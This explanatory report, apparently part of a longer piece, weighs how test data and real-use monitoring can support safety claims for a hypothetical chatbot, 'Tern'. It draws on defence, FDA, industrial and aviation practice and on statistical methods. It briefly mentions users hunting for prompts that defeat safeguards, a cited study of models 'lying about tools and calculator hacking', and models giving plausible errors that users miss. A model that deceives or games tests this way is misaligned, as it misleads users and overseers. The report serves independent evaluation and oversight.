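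The law is stricter about criteria. A contractor that has helped to develop, produce or test a system may not be involved "in any way" in setting the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating the results of the operational test. The only exception is a contractor whose only involvement was testing for the federal government. If Tern were a major weapon, its owner would have no say in which replies count as dangerous in the test that determines Tern's future.

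The Director may need outside experts too, and some of the best may have worked on the weapon. The law prevents the Director from hiring those who did as advisers on its test, but the Director may waive this rule after stating in writing that there are sufficient safeguards for their impartiality. The department's Inspector General reviews every waiver. The waiver covers only the hiring of advisers, so the Director cannot use it to let a developer set the criteria.

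The programme pays for the test out of the money for the weapon itself, but the law gives it little control over how the testers spend that money. People are suspicious of auditors because their clients pay them, but a weapons programme cannot choose a cheaper or friendlier tester. For a major weapon, the Director has to approve the test plan in writing, including its planned funding, and decides how many copies of the weapon the testers need. A programme that budgets too little cannot start the test, and without the test it cannot move beyond a small first production run.

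After the test, the Director writes a report on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees of Congress must receive the same report as the Secretary of Defense, who may attach comments but cannot change its form or content. Full production of a major weapon cannot begin until Congress has the report. If the military starts using the weapon earlier, the Director must send the report as soon as practicable.

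Section 139 of the U.S. Code, as amended to 2022, protects the Director's position. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The Director and staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the Director may see any department record the work requires. The President can dismiss the Director but must explain why to both houses of Congress. The law also entitles the Director to "sufficient professional staff" but sets no number.

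### The 2025 cut to the Director's office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), put the office's senior leaders on leave, appointed an acting head and ended support from contract staff within seven days. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that were not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The memo does not identify these functions or explain how he calculated the saving. It requires the office to continue its duties under the law.

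The planned reduction to 30 civilians was a cut of 76 percent from the office's authorised positions, or 63 percent from its actual civilian staff. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) put the number of authorised civilian positions at 126, but many were empty. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that 94 people worked there before the order, 82 of them civilians. Staffing later recovered to 45 positions.

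The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had simplified some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They feared that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. According to Military Times, they identified electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise.

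The Institute for Defense Analyses, an outside research institute, managed the repository of test data that the Director's staff used. For about two months after work under a support contract stopped, the staff had trouble getting test data to reuse. Independent analysis of a contractor's flights requires access to this data. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the department should have its own repository.

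The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, merged with others or ended, and that the office had decided others no longer needed oversight, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole decline. The decline still matters because the instruction requires the Director to approve test plans only for programmes on the oversight list.

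In February 2026 the list covered only 15 of about 110 programmes in the department's fast-track route for buying weapons, known as the middle tier of acquisition, although the office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Officers in the Director's office warned GAO that the services could use this route to avoid the tests that the law requires for major weapons. The argument for accepting this risk is that soldiers without a new weapon are in danger too. Hegseth made that argument in November 2025, when he announced a wider reform of weapons buying and said that "speed to delivery" was now the department's organising principle.

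Critics have mainly relied on the office's history. Senator Jack Reed called the cut "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it. In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to justify it. In their letter, quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, they wrote that Congress created the office in 1983 after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests. Neither these cases nor GAO's findings prove that the 2025 cut has harmed anyone. Military Times points out that GAO identified a risk, not a weapon that reached troops with an undetected fault. Such a fault might take years to appear, and a smaller office is less likely to find it.

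In a separate report on test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations for revising the department's rules, including earlier involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and continual advice from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Earlier involvement would make integrated testing easier, since testers could ask for camouflage nets and soldier pilots before the contractor had fixed its plans. However, the recommended changes would also give testers more work. By June 2026, the Director's office was reviewing whether its staff matched its workload, and GAO had asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track programmes.

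The public can now see less of the office's work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported on 31 August 2026 that the department had ended public access to its reports on weapons tests. Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which relays an account from the magazine Responsible Statecraft, adds that the department moved 25 years of annual reports from public view to a secure internal network. Officials argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from many reports and identify weaknesses in American defences. That danger is plausible, since 25 years of reports can reveal a pattern that a single report may not.

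Section 139 requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of each annual report, free of restrictions on sharing, whenever the main version is restricted. It does not require the department to publish that version. The annual report must also assess the year's waivers of test requirements and departures from approved test plans. Without the report, outsiders will struggle to learn how often programmes follow the rules on reusing data and how often they obtain an exception.

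## How do medicine, aviation and industrial safety treat evidence from before and after release?

Military testers who run short of data can usually arrange another flight, but a medical software company may need hundreds of new patients with the same disease, so it has a stronger reason to reuse old test data. When their products have worked for years, makers of aircraft and factory equipment would like regulators to accept that record in place of some of the usual evidence.

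### Testing a new program on old scans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans for a doctor to examine. Suppose a company sells a program that detects lung cancer. To test a new version, the company needs scans for which specialists have already established whether there is a cancer, and where. If five in 1,000 people scanned have lung cancer, the company would have to scan 60,000 people to collect scans of 300 people with cancer.

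In its non-binding guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), the FDA therefore lets companies add cancers to a test, including some that doctors find hard to see. The FDA warns that the results may not apply to ordinary patients, and suggests that companies also report results for an unselected series of patients. It advises against choosing scans based on how the company's own program performed on them. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, built from a model's own failures, would go against this advice.

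The company should also keep the test scans away from the program's developers. The FDA encourages companies to collect new scans for each new version, because a program tested repeatedly on the same scans can "implicitly or explicitly become tuned to the test data". A company that still wants to reuse scans has to show that doing so does not unreasonably bias the results.

The FDA recommends that such a company draw each test at random from a database that keeps growing. If the database holds 5,000 scans and each test uses 500, two tests will share about 50 scans. If the database doubles before the second test, they will share about 25. The FDA also recommends that the company set a small, fixed limit on how often it uses each scan, and retire scans from outdated equipment.

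Only the assessment team should see the test scans, and it should give the developers only summary results. The team should log every use of the data, including who used them, under what conditions and with what result. The log should include tests that the company never reported to the FDA, so that an inspector could find out if the company tried nine versions and submitted the best.

When a company reuses some of its scans, the FDA also wants separate results for the old and the new ones. Suppose the program finds 267 of 300 cancers (89 percent), including 184 of the 200 that the company had used before (92 percent) but only 83 of the 100 new ones (83 percent). Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so the developers may have tuned the program to the old scans. The new cancers might also be harder to see, just as the new ImageNet pictures were harder to classify. Testing an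 earlier version that nobody had tuned to either group would help distinguish these explanations.

Doctors, too, can learn a test by remembering its scans. For studies in which doctors read scans with and without a program's help, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends waiting at least four weeks before the same doctors read the same scans again. It also recommends new doctors for each new study. If the company has changed only how the program displays its marks, and has not trained the program further, the company may be able to reuse the old scans with new doctors.

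### How much feedback is safe?

Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018), in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, simulated a developer who repeatedly modifies a program and tests it on the same data. The program could overfit to that data even when the developer saw only its overall score. Hiding individual scans from developers is therefore not enough, and the FDA's limit on the number of uses also matters.

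The researchers then tried Thresholdout, the program by Dwork and colleagues that adds noise to its answers. It greatly reduced overfitting in their simulations and made the reported scores only slightly less certain. A regulator would still need to know whether it works as well with the few hundred cases in a typical medical test.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) offers methods for such small tests. These methods reveal less than a score, for example only whether a change to the program is acceptable. A developer can still propose one change after a yes and a different one after a no, so over five rounds there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 changes the developer might propose. If a regulator wants at most a 5 percent chance of approving any unacceptable change, the simplest method is to allow each of the 31 a 0.16 percent chance of passing wrongly. But a small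 test with such a strict standard would also reject many good changes.

The paper makes the standard less strict in two ways. When a change passes, its share of the 5 percent goes to other changes. The calculation also accounts for the similarity between successive versions, which tend to do well or badly by chance on the same cases. Mania and colleagues found that the same similarity protects image tests.

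### Rare harms after approval

Even a well-designed trial can be too small to reveal a rare harm. Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of including at least one such patient, and doctors might blame a single case on something else. If a million people take the drug after approval, it will harm about 100 of them. Trials also tend to be short and to exclude people who are pregnant, very ill or taking several other medicines, so they can miss harms that are common among the patients who later use the drug.

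After approval, doctors, patients and companies send regulators reports of suspected harms. These reports can show that a danger exists, especially when the injury is otherwise rare, but they can't show how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many people took the drug safely. If one drug has 40 reports of liver failure and another has 10, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have four times as many users, or a newspaper story may have prompted more reports. The folder of flagged chats from Tern can't show how common a problem is for the same reasons.

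Individual reports work best as a reason to investigate further. To estimate a rate, researchers need records that follow everyone who took the drug, such as insurance claims or a patient register. They also have to allow for differences between patients, since doctors may have given one drug to sicker people. The FDA calls such evidence real-world evidence and can count it towards an approval if the data are relevant and reliable.

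AI medical devices are harder to regulate because a manufacturer may want to update its program several times a year. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them. The FDA judges the proposed tests before anyone knows their results. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

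### When is a component "proven in use"?

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. It allows a manufacturer to argue that a component is "proven in use", meaning that its service record is evidence of its safety.

Cristal Standards (2026), an industry blog, lists the conditions. The component must have a documented and stable operating history in an environment that matches the intended one. Its design must not have changed significantly during that time, and someone must have recorded, classified and investigated its failures. Ten good years in a dry factory would not show that the valve controller can survive salt water on an oil platform. If the manufacturer replaced its processor after six years, it could not simply add the last four years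 to the first six.

Even a good record does not remove the need for other protection. O'Reilly's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508* explains that manufacturers can use failure data from users instead of meeting the standard's requirement on the share of failures that are safe. But the system must then have enough redundancy to keep working if one part fails.

The number of hours depends on how rare the failures have to be. As Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains, an analyst with many recorded failures can estimate the rate by dividing their number by the hours of operation. If there have been no failures, the rule of three works for hours as it does for conversations, provided the failure rate is constant. For 95 percent confidence, a component that runs continuously needs roughly these periods without a dangerous failure:

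| Rate to rule out | Hours without a failure | Time needed with 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 34 years |

A single failure increases each figure by more than half. If users report only half of all failures, a record without failures has to be twice as long. The calculation also treats 10,000 devices running for a day as equal to one device running for 27 years, but a fault that appears only after five years of wear would not show up in a month-old fleet. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, has a similar table of service hours.

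Decades of operation without a failure can support only a modest reliability claim. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, describes a claim he reviewed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission between 2008 and 2010. A US company and its partner wanted to use their software in new power reactors, citing four or five decades of operation without a failure. Forty years at a single plant is about 350,000 hours, which rules out only failure rates above roughly one every 13 years. Ten plants would improve that to one every 130 years, if all used the same version and kept proper records.

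Some safety software sits idle for years until an emergency, and those idle years are poor evidence that it will work when needed. A shutdown program that has succeeded in all 20 emergencies so far could still fail in up to 14 percent of future ones, at 95 percent confidence. Time matters even less for software than for hardware, because software does not wear out but fails when it receives an input that its designers handled wrongly. A year of varied inputs may therefore be better evidence than 20 years of the same routine.

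### Service history in aviation

Aircraft makers normally show that their software is safe by following DO-178C, the main guidance for onboard software. It assigns software to levels according to how severe the effects of a failure could be. A failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while a failure of level D software would have only minor effects. Service history, the record of software already in use, can replace some of the usual evidence.

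Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, examined how well service history works as evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy. Under DO-178C, a company must agree with the certification authority on the service history it will use, and it cannot rely on that history in isolation from the rest of the development process. The authority looks at the length of the record, the error rate, the changes made, version control and the quality of problem reports.

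Suppose a navigation program has flown for two million hours on cargo planes, and its maker wants to sell it for helicopters. The maker has to show that the cargo flights used every mode and the relevant combinations of inputs that a helicopter would need. Any part of the program that was switched off on the cargo planes must stay off in the helicopter. The maker also has to examine differences in the hardware and, for each change to the program during those two million hours, consider whether the hours before the change still count.

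A related standard for air traffic systems, DO-278A, covers cases where a program's clean record may have depended on protection from other equipment. If other equipment on the cargo planes removed faulty inputs before they reached the navigation program, the program's clean record would be weak evidence of how it handles such inputs. Under DO-278A, the maker of an air traffic system has to show that the new installation will provide the same protection, or carry out additional tests.

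Standards differ greatly in how much service history they require. ED-153, European guidance for air traffic software, requires one year (8,760 hours) without a failure at its second-highest level of assurance and six months at the level below. It does not allow service history as evidence at the highest level. By the rule of three, one year without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one per 2,900 hours. Mutuel and colleagues attribute the required periods to engineering judgement and experience, so the periods make sense only alongside other evidence that the software is sound.

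Mutuel and colleagues propose a stricter calculation. If *P* is the highest acceptable probability of a dangerous event per flight hour, and *C* is the component's contribution to that event, the required period is:

hours of service = *C* / *P*

For a catastrophic event, *P* is one in a billion. If a component contributes 10 percent of the risk, it needs a record of 100 million hours with no more than one failure. Even this record gives limited assurance, because a component that failed at twice the permitted rate would still have a 41 percent chance of passing. The researchers also admit that *C* is hard to establish, and they assume that design faults occur as often as random breakdowns because they have no better statistics.

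When three researchers at Thales Avionics followed the existing criteria step by step, most paths led to rejecting the service history. It could usually help only in restricted cases at level D, where a failure would do little harm. Their employer could benefit if service history were easier to use, which makes this negative finding more convincing.

Poor records are a large part of the problem. Airlines often send failure data to manufacturers in monthly batches, without the exact time of each failure. Airlines, repair centres and manufacturers also collect data for different purposes, and a mechanic who needs to get a plane back into service may not record what a safety analyst needs. Mutuel and colleagues conclude that the data will probably be inadequate unless the manufacturer plans for this use when it designs the product. Miller gave similar advice about defence experiments.

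Aviation authorities also consider a company's past methods. FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) lets companies keep using processes they established under DO-178B, the previous version of the guidance, for new software. The processes must have no known deficiencies and must already have been used by the company for software in a certified product. The FAA thus carries over confidence in how a company works, but the new software still has to go through that process.

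For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author of a piece of work to verify it. That person may be a colleague at the same company, so the rule protects against an engineer's blind spots but not against pressure from the employer. Mutuel and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for service history. At the three highest levels, they would supplement the first description of the system with a second, independent one, because people's descriptions depend on what they notice.

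### Could a chatbot qualify?

Tern would easily meet the requirement for a long record. With 10 million conversations a month and a new version every two weeks, each version handles about five million conversations. If none of them contained a dangerous reply, the company could rule out a rate above 0.6 per million, far below the one in 100,000 that worried it. A maker of valve controllers might wait years for comparable evidence.

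The harder condition to meet is recording failures reliably. When a valve controller fails, the pressure rises and an engineer investigates, but Tern's users and its classifier both miss dangerous replies. Two weeks without a confirmed failure is therefore weak evidence that Tern is safe.

Frequent updates create another obstacle. The maker of the navigation program can often show that a change to its display did not affect the route calculations. But training a language model further can alter its behaviour on subjects the engineers did not mean to change, so they cannot easily tell which old results still hold. Other parts of Tern are easier to separate. For example, the company can test a new blocking classifier on stored replies.

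The way people use a chatbot also changes more than the way a factory uses its equipment. People find new tasks for a chatbot, and some search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, whereas nobody creates new kinds of pressure to fool a valve controller. A chatbot's record from before an attack became public is weak evidence of how well it will resist that attack afterwards.

A chatbot developer could adopt the FDA's controls on test data now, but its engineers would work more slowly because they could no longer read the test failures.

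Of these fields' methods, the FDA's advance approval of planned changes suits an AI model best because it allows for changes to the product. Tern's owner could agree with an outside evaluator on the tests and pass marks for the next version before training it. The lung cancer program has only one task, however, and specialists can usually identify the cancers it missed. For a general chatbot, the company and the evaluator would first have to agree on which of its thousands of uses to test.

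## What goes wrong when test data and monitoring data are pooled, and how can they be combined?

Once Tern's company has results from both tests and real use, it may want a single failure rate. The easiest way to get one is pooling: add up all the failures and divide by all the trials. Suppose the company does this for two versions of Tern. It has recently enlarged its set of hard prompts, and the new version has had less time in public, so the two versions have different mixtures of data:

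| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard test prompts | 30 failures in 1,000 (3%) | 100 in 5,000 (2%) |
| Ordinary conversations | 9 in 9,000 (0.10%) | 4 in 5,000 (0.08%) |
| Pooled | 39 in 10,000 (0.39%) | 104 in 10,000 (1.04%) |

The new version fails less often than the old one both on hard prompts and in ordinary conversations. Its pooled failure rate is still more than twice as high, because hard prompts make up half of its data but only a tenth of the old version's. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It disappears if the company uses the same mixture of hard prompts and ordinary conversations for both versions. When hard prompts make up a tenth of the data, the old version fails 0.39 percent of the time and the new one 0.27 percent. The new version also does better at any other mixture.

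A significance test would not catch the mistake. Pooling makes the new version look worse by more than five standard errors, a difference that chance would almost never produce. The correct comparisons give weak evidence that the new version is better, because the difference on hard prompts is borderline and the difference in ordinary conversations could easily be luck.

### Other errors that pooling causes

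A large source can swamp a small one. Suppose staff audit 2,000 randomly chosen Tern conversations and find invented references in 12 (0.6 percent). Test prompts are cheaper, so the company has a language model write 100,000 of them, and Tern invents a reference in 100 replies (0.1 percent). The pooled rate is 0.11 percent. If the audit had found three times as many failures, the pooled rate would still be only 0.13 percent, so a serious problem in real use would barely change it. The large total also makes the pooled rate look precise, with a margin of error of only 0.02 percentage points, even though the rate is far below the audit's 0.6 percent.

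Flagged conversations cause the opposite error. Tern recommends a dangerous dose about 100 times a month, in 10 million conversations. The classifier flags roughly 50,000 conversations, including 80 of these. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 flagged conversations and find eight dangerous replies, then read 20,000 unflagged ones and find none. Pooling gives eight in 25,000, which would mean 3,200 dangerous replies a month, 32 times the true number. Taking prompts from real users does not prevent this kind of bias. For six of nine kinds of banned content, Williams and colleagues estimated the failure rate better by replaying a uniform sample of traffic than by using OpenAI's Challenging Prompts.

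If the company counts only the failures that users report, its estimate will be too low. Suppose 10 million conversations contain 100 dangerous replies, and users report five of them. The company would estimate one failure in 2 million conversations, when the true rate is one in 100,000. Reporting can also change from one model to the next. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes research by Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions avoided fewer questions but gave more plausible wrong answers. People overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. Complaints about a new model may therefore fall because its mistakes are harder to notice. Adding user reports to flagged conversations does not make their biases cancel, because nobody knows the size of either.

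Pooling can also mix results from different versions of a model. If one version of Tern invents references in 0.6 percent of conversations and the next in 0.2 percent, pooling a month split evenly between them gives 0.4 percent, which is wrong for both versions. Even changing the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model varies its replies, can change the failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the failure rate on the same prompts was about 6.8 percent at a temperature of 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0.

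The same event can enter the data more than once. A classifier may flag a dangerous reply that a user also reports, and an engineer may later turn the conversation into a test prompt. Unless all three records share an identifier, the failure is counted three times.

Engineers may also confuse faults with failures. A fault is a defect in the system, and one fault can cause many failures or none. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Engineers therefore cannot simply add the number of faults found in testing to the number of failures in use.

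### Separate reporting and stratification

The simplest remedy is to report test data and monitoring data separately, stating for each the system version, the definition of failure and how the company chose the inputs. This is enough for many decisions. For example, a company can require a new version to do well both on hard prompts and in ordinary use without combining the two sets of results.

If the company needs an overall rate, it can weight the failure rate for each group of conversations by the group's share of real use. This method, called stratification, also corrects for reviewing flagged conversations at a higher rate. Eight dangerous replies in 5,000 flagged conversations suggest about 80 among the month's 50,000 flags. Reviewers found none in 20,000 unflagged conversations, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1,500 that the classifier missed among the remaining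 9.95 million. The estimated total therefore ranges from about 80 to about 1,580, which is wide but includes the true total of 100. To narrow the range, the company should spend more of its reviewers' time on unflagged conversations.

Zhao describes a related technique called importance sampling. Testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then give those results correspondingly less weight. This lets a single test both find faults and estimate their frequency, but the testers have to know how likely each case was to enter the test and how often it occurs in use.

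Stratification can still fail if a group is too broad, such as a coding category that covers both short scripts and long repairs. Even the format of a prompt can matter. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues, who found that reformatting prompts without changing their meaning changed the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points.

### Hierarchical models

Dividing data into many groups leaves some with very little. Suppose staff have audited 20 conversations about medicines for pets and found one failure. The observed rate is 5 percent, but one conversation more or less would change it greatly. A hierarchical model handles this by assuming that the groups' failure rates are related, so that each group borrows information from the others. In one common version, the estimate for a group is:

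(failures in the group + *μν*) / (trials in the group + *ν*)

Here *μ* is the average failure rate across groups, and *ν* measures, in trials, how closely the groups resemble one another. The model estimates both from the data. If *μ* is 1 percent and *ν* is 100, the estimate for pet medicines falls from 5 to 1.7 percent. A group with 100 failures in 2,000 trials has the same observed rate, but its estimate falls only to 4.8 percent because it has enough data of its own.

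This makes estimates for small groups more stable, which is why *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) suggests such models for benchmarks in which some tasks have far fewer questions than others. But a group with few trials may really be unusual. If Tern is much worse at doses for pets, the statistical model will underestimate the problem until staff have audited more conversations.

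### Combining two tests of the Stryker vehicle

The US Army tested the Stryker, a family of armoured vehicles, in 2003. In *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues used a hierarchical model to combine data from the developmental and operational tests of eight variants. They counted system aborts, failures that stop a vehicle from entering service or force its immediate removal. The Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between aborts.

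The developmental test recorded 131 aborts in 192,793 miles, and the two-week operational test recorded 68 in 66,749 miles. The usual analysis uses only the operational test and divides each variant's miles by its aborts. This works poorly for the commander's vehicle, which had one abort in 8,494 miles. Six of these vehicles covered that distance between them, none driving more than about 2,000 miles. In the developmental test, the same variant had averaged about 2,200 miles between aborts, and engineers had made no major changes since.

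Dickinson and colleagues let each variant have its own reliability but assumed that all eight came from a common distribution. They also assumed that moving from the developmental to the operational test multiplied every variant's average distance by the same factor. The model estimated this factor at 0.83, a loss of 17 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 1.26. The following estimates are for the operational test, in miles between aborts, with 95 percent intervals:

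| Variant | Operational aborts | Operational test alone | Both tests combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Medical evacuation | 0 | at least 657 | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |
| Infantry carrier | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
| Engineer vehicle | 13 | 290 (170 to 545) | 607 (344 to 1,043) |

The change for the commander's vehicle is convincing because the original estimate was implausible. The medical vehicle has no developmental data and no aborts, so its estimate comes almost entirely from the other variants, and the interval is suitably wide.

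The infantry carrier is a more difficult case. It had plenty of operational data, yet its estimate rose from below the Army's 1,000-mile requirement to above it, although both intervals include 1,000 miles. The engineer vehicle's estimate doubled and now lies outside its original interval. Part of these increases may come from the change in formula rather than the added data. The usual analysis assumes that the risk of an abort is the same for every mile, while the combined model found that the risk falls as a vehicle travels further without an abort. Under that model, a vehicle looks less reliable in a short test than it would over a longer distance.

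The shared factor may explain some of the rest. The engineer vehicle averaged 717 miles between aborts in the developmental test and 290 in the operational test, a 60 percent drop, but the model applies a 17 percent drop to every variant. If soldiers damaged its mine plough in ways that test drivers did not, for instance, the model would partly hide the problem. Dickinson and colleagues describe the combined estimates as more accurate and more precise. The narrower intervals for variants with few aborts support the claim of greater precision, but they did not check the estimates' accuracy against the vehicles' later performance in service.

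The data also needed a correction for double counting. In nine cases, mechanics repairing one abort discovered another, and the second was recorded with a distance of zero miles. The researchers divided the first abort's distance between the two, keeping the total the same. For example, they could split 1,028 miles into 822.4 and 205.6.

A model's conclusion can also come from its assumptions rather than the data. *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman) analyses a fictional family of four vehicles over three rounds of testing and repair. The combined analysis showed all four becoming more reliable after each round, whereas the usual analysis showed this for only two. But the model used in the combined analysis assumed that every vehicle would improve. The paper acknowledges this and recommends checking how much the results depend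 on such assumptions.

A similar model for Tern could treat topics as variants and assume that failure rates in use are a fixed multiple of those in tests. That assumption may not hold, since no single multiple would have corrected OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts for both lying about tools and calculator hacking.

### Giving test results less weight

The company may believe that its test says something about real use, but less than an audit of real conversations does. A power prior expresses this belief as a weight, *a*, between 0 and 1. It uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results if the failure rate were *θ*:

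updated belief about *θ* ∝ initial belief × likelihood of the audit × (likelihood of the test)^*a*

A weight of 0 ignores the test, and a weight of 1 treats a test prompt as equal to an audited conversation. Suppose Tern invents a reference once in a test of 1,000 prompts and in 12 of 2,000 randomly audited conversations. If the company begins with a uniform prior, which considers every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the estimate is:

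(1 + 12 + *a*) / (2 + 2,000 + 1,000*a*)

| Weight of the test | Equivalent number of audited conversations | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.65% | 0.35 to 1.05% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.62% | 0.33 to 1.00% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.54% | 0.29 to 0.86% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.47% | 0.26 to 0.74% |

(The first estimate is slightly above the audit's 0.60 percent because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one failure in two trials.)

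Full pooling gives the narrowest interval, but the failure rates in testing and real use seem to differ. If they were the same, the chance of at most one of the 13 failures occurring in the test would be only about 4 percent. The company therefore has some reason to give the test data a low weight.

A low weight reduces a biased test's influence but doesn't correct the bias, and a large test can still outweigh the audit. If the test has 100,000 prompts and 100 failures, a weight of 0.1 makes it count as 10,000 conversations against the audit's 2,000, and the estimate falls to 0.19 percent. Limiting how many conversations a test can count for, however many prompts it contains, would be safer.

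### Who chooses the weight, and when?

Suppose the company has promised not to release a version that invents references in more than 0.5 percent of conversations. In the example, any weight above about 0.75 would bring the estimate below this limit. An analyst who chose the weight after the audit could decide whether Tern passed.

The company should therefore fix the weight before the audit begins. Its engineers know best how closely the prompts resemble real requests, but they also want to release the product, so somebody with no stake in the release should make the final choice and record the reasons. Statistical methods can instead derive a weight from how well the two sources agree, but 13 failures are too few to estimate it precisely.

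Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019), in *"How Much Testing Is Enough?" 25 Years Later*, conclude from military testing that deciding which data are relevant will always require expert knowledge and documentation. They stress that analysts need to know how earlier testers scored failures. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which offers a Bayesian method for testing language models, likewise allows earlier evidence to be reused "when justified", so someone has to justify the reuse.

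The company can make the choice less important by publishing estimates for a range of weights. If Tern passes at every reasonable weight, the choice among them doesn't change the result. If it passes only when the test has nearly full weight, the company should audit more conversations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) handle disagreement about initial beliefs in a similar way in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They calculate results for a range of priors because the choice of a single prior is often controversial.

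### Conservative inference from failure-free operation

Sometimes a company has a long record of operation with no failures. If it starts with a uniform prior and sees *n* conversations without a failure, the probability that the next *n* will also have none is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or just over one half. To justify a higher probability, it needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how Tern's safeguards work.

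An assessor can express such knowledge as a prior, but few people could honestly say how likely they consider every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs from the assessor. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the method finds the result least favourable to the claim of reliability across all the priors that fit these beliefs.

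Suppose the company wants to claim that Tern recommends a dangerous dose in no more than one in 100,000 conversations. An outside assessor is 50 percent confident that the rate is much lower still, at most one in 10 million. The least favourable prior puts half the probability at exactly one in 10 million and the other half just above one in 100,000, where a clean record is as likely as it can be while the claim is false. If *c* is the assessor's initial confidence, *ε* the very low rate and *b* the rate in the claim, the confidence in the claim after *n* conversations without a failure is at least:

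*c*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

After 300,000 randomly chosen conversations with no dangerous replies, the assessor can be 95 percent confident. An assessor who started at 90 percent confidence would reach 99 percent, but one who started at 10 percent would reach only 68 percent. The formula shows how much the conclusion depends on what the assessor believed beforehand.

Now suppose the assessor says only that there is a 50 percent chance that the rate is below one in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts half the probability just below that rate and half just above it. A clean record is almost equally likely in either case, so the assessor's guaranteed confidence stays at 50 percent after any number of conversations. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) argues that the method, though it may seem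 absurdly pessimistic, is no more conservative than the assessor's limited beliefs and observations warrant.

The same paper describes a surprising result by Littlewood and Wright. When software fails a test and engineers fix the fault, keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing can be more cautious than discarding the earlier results and starting again. Suppose Tern has to show with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1 percent. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, this takes 2,995 independent trials without a failure. If Tern fails on trial 500, starting again requires another 2,995 trials, while keeping the failure in the record requires about 4,740 in total, or about 4,240 more. If the failure comes on trial 2,900, starting again is the stricter choice, so a careful assessor could calculate how many more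 trials each method requires and demand the larger number.

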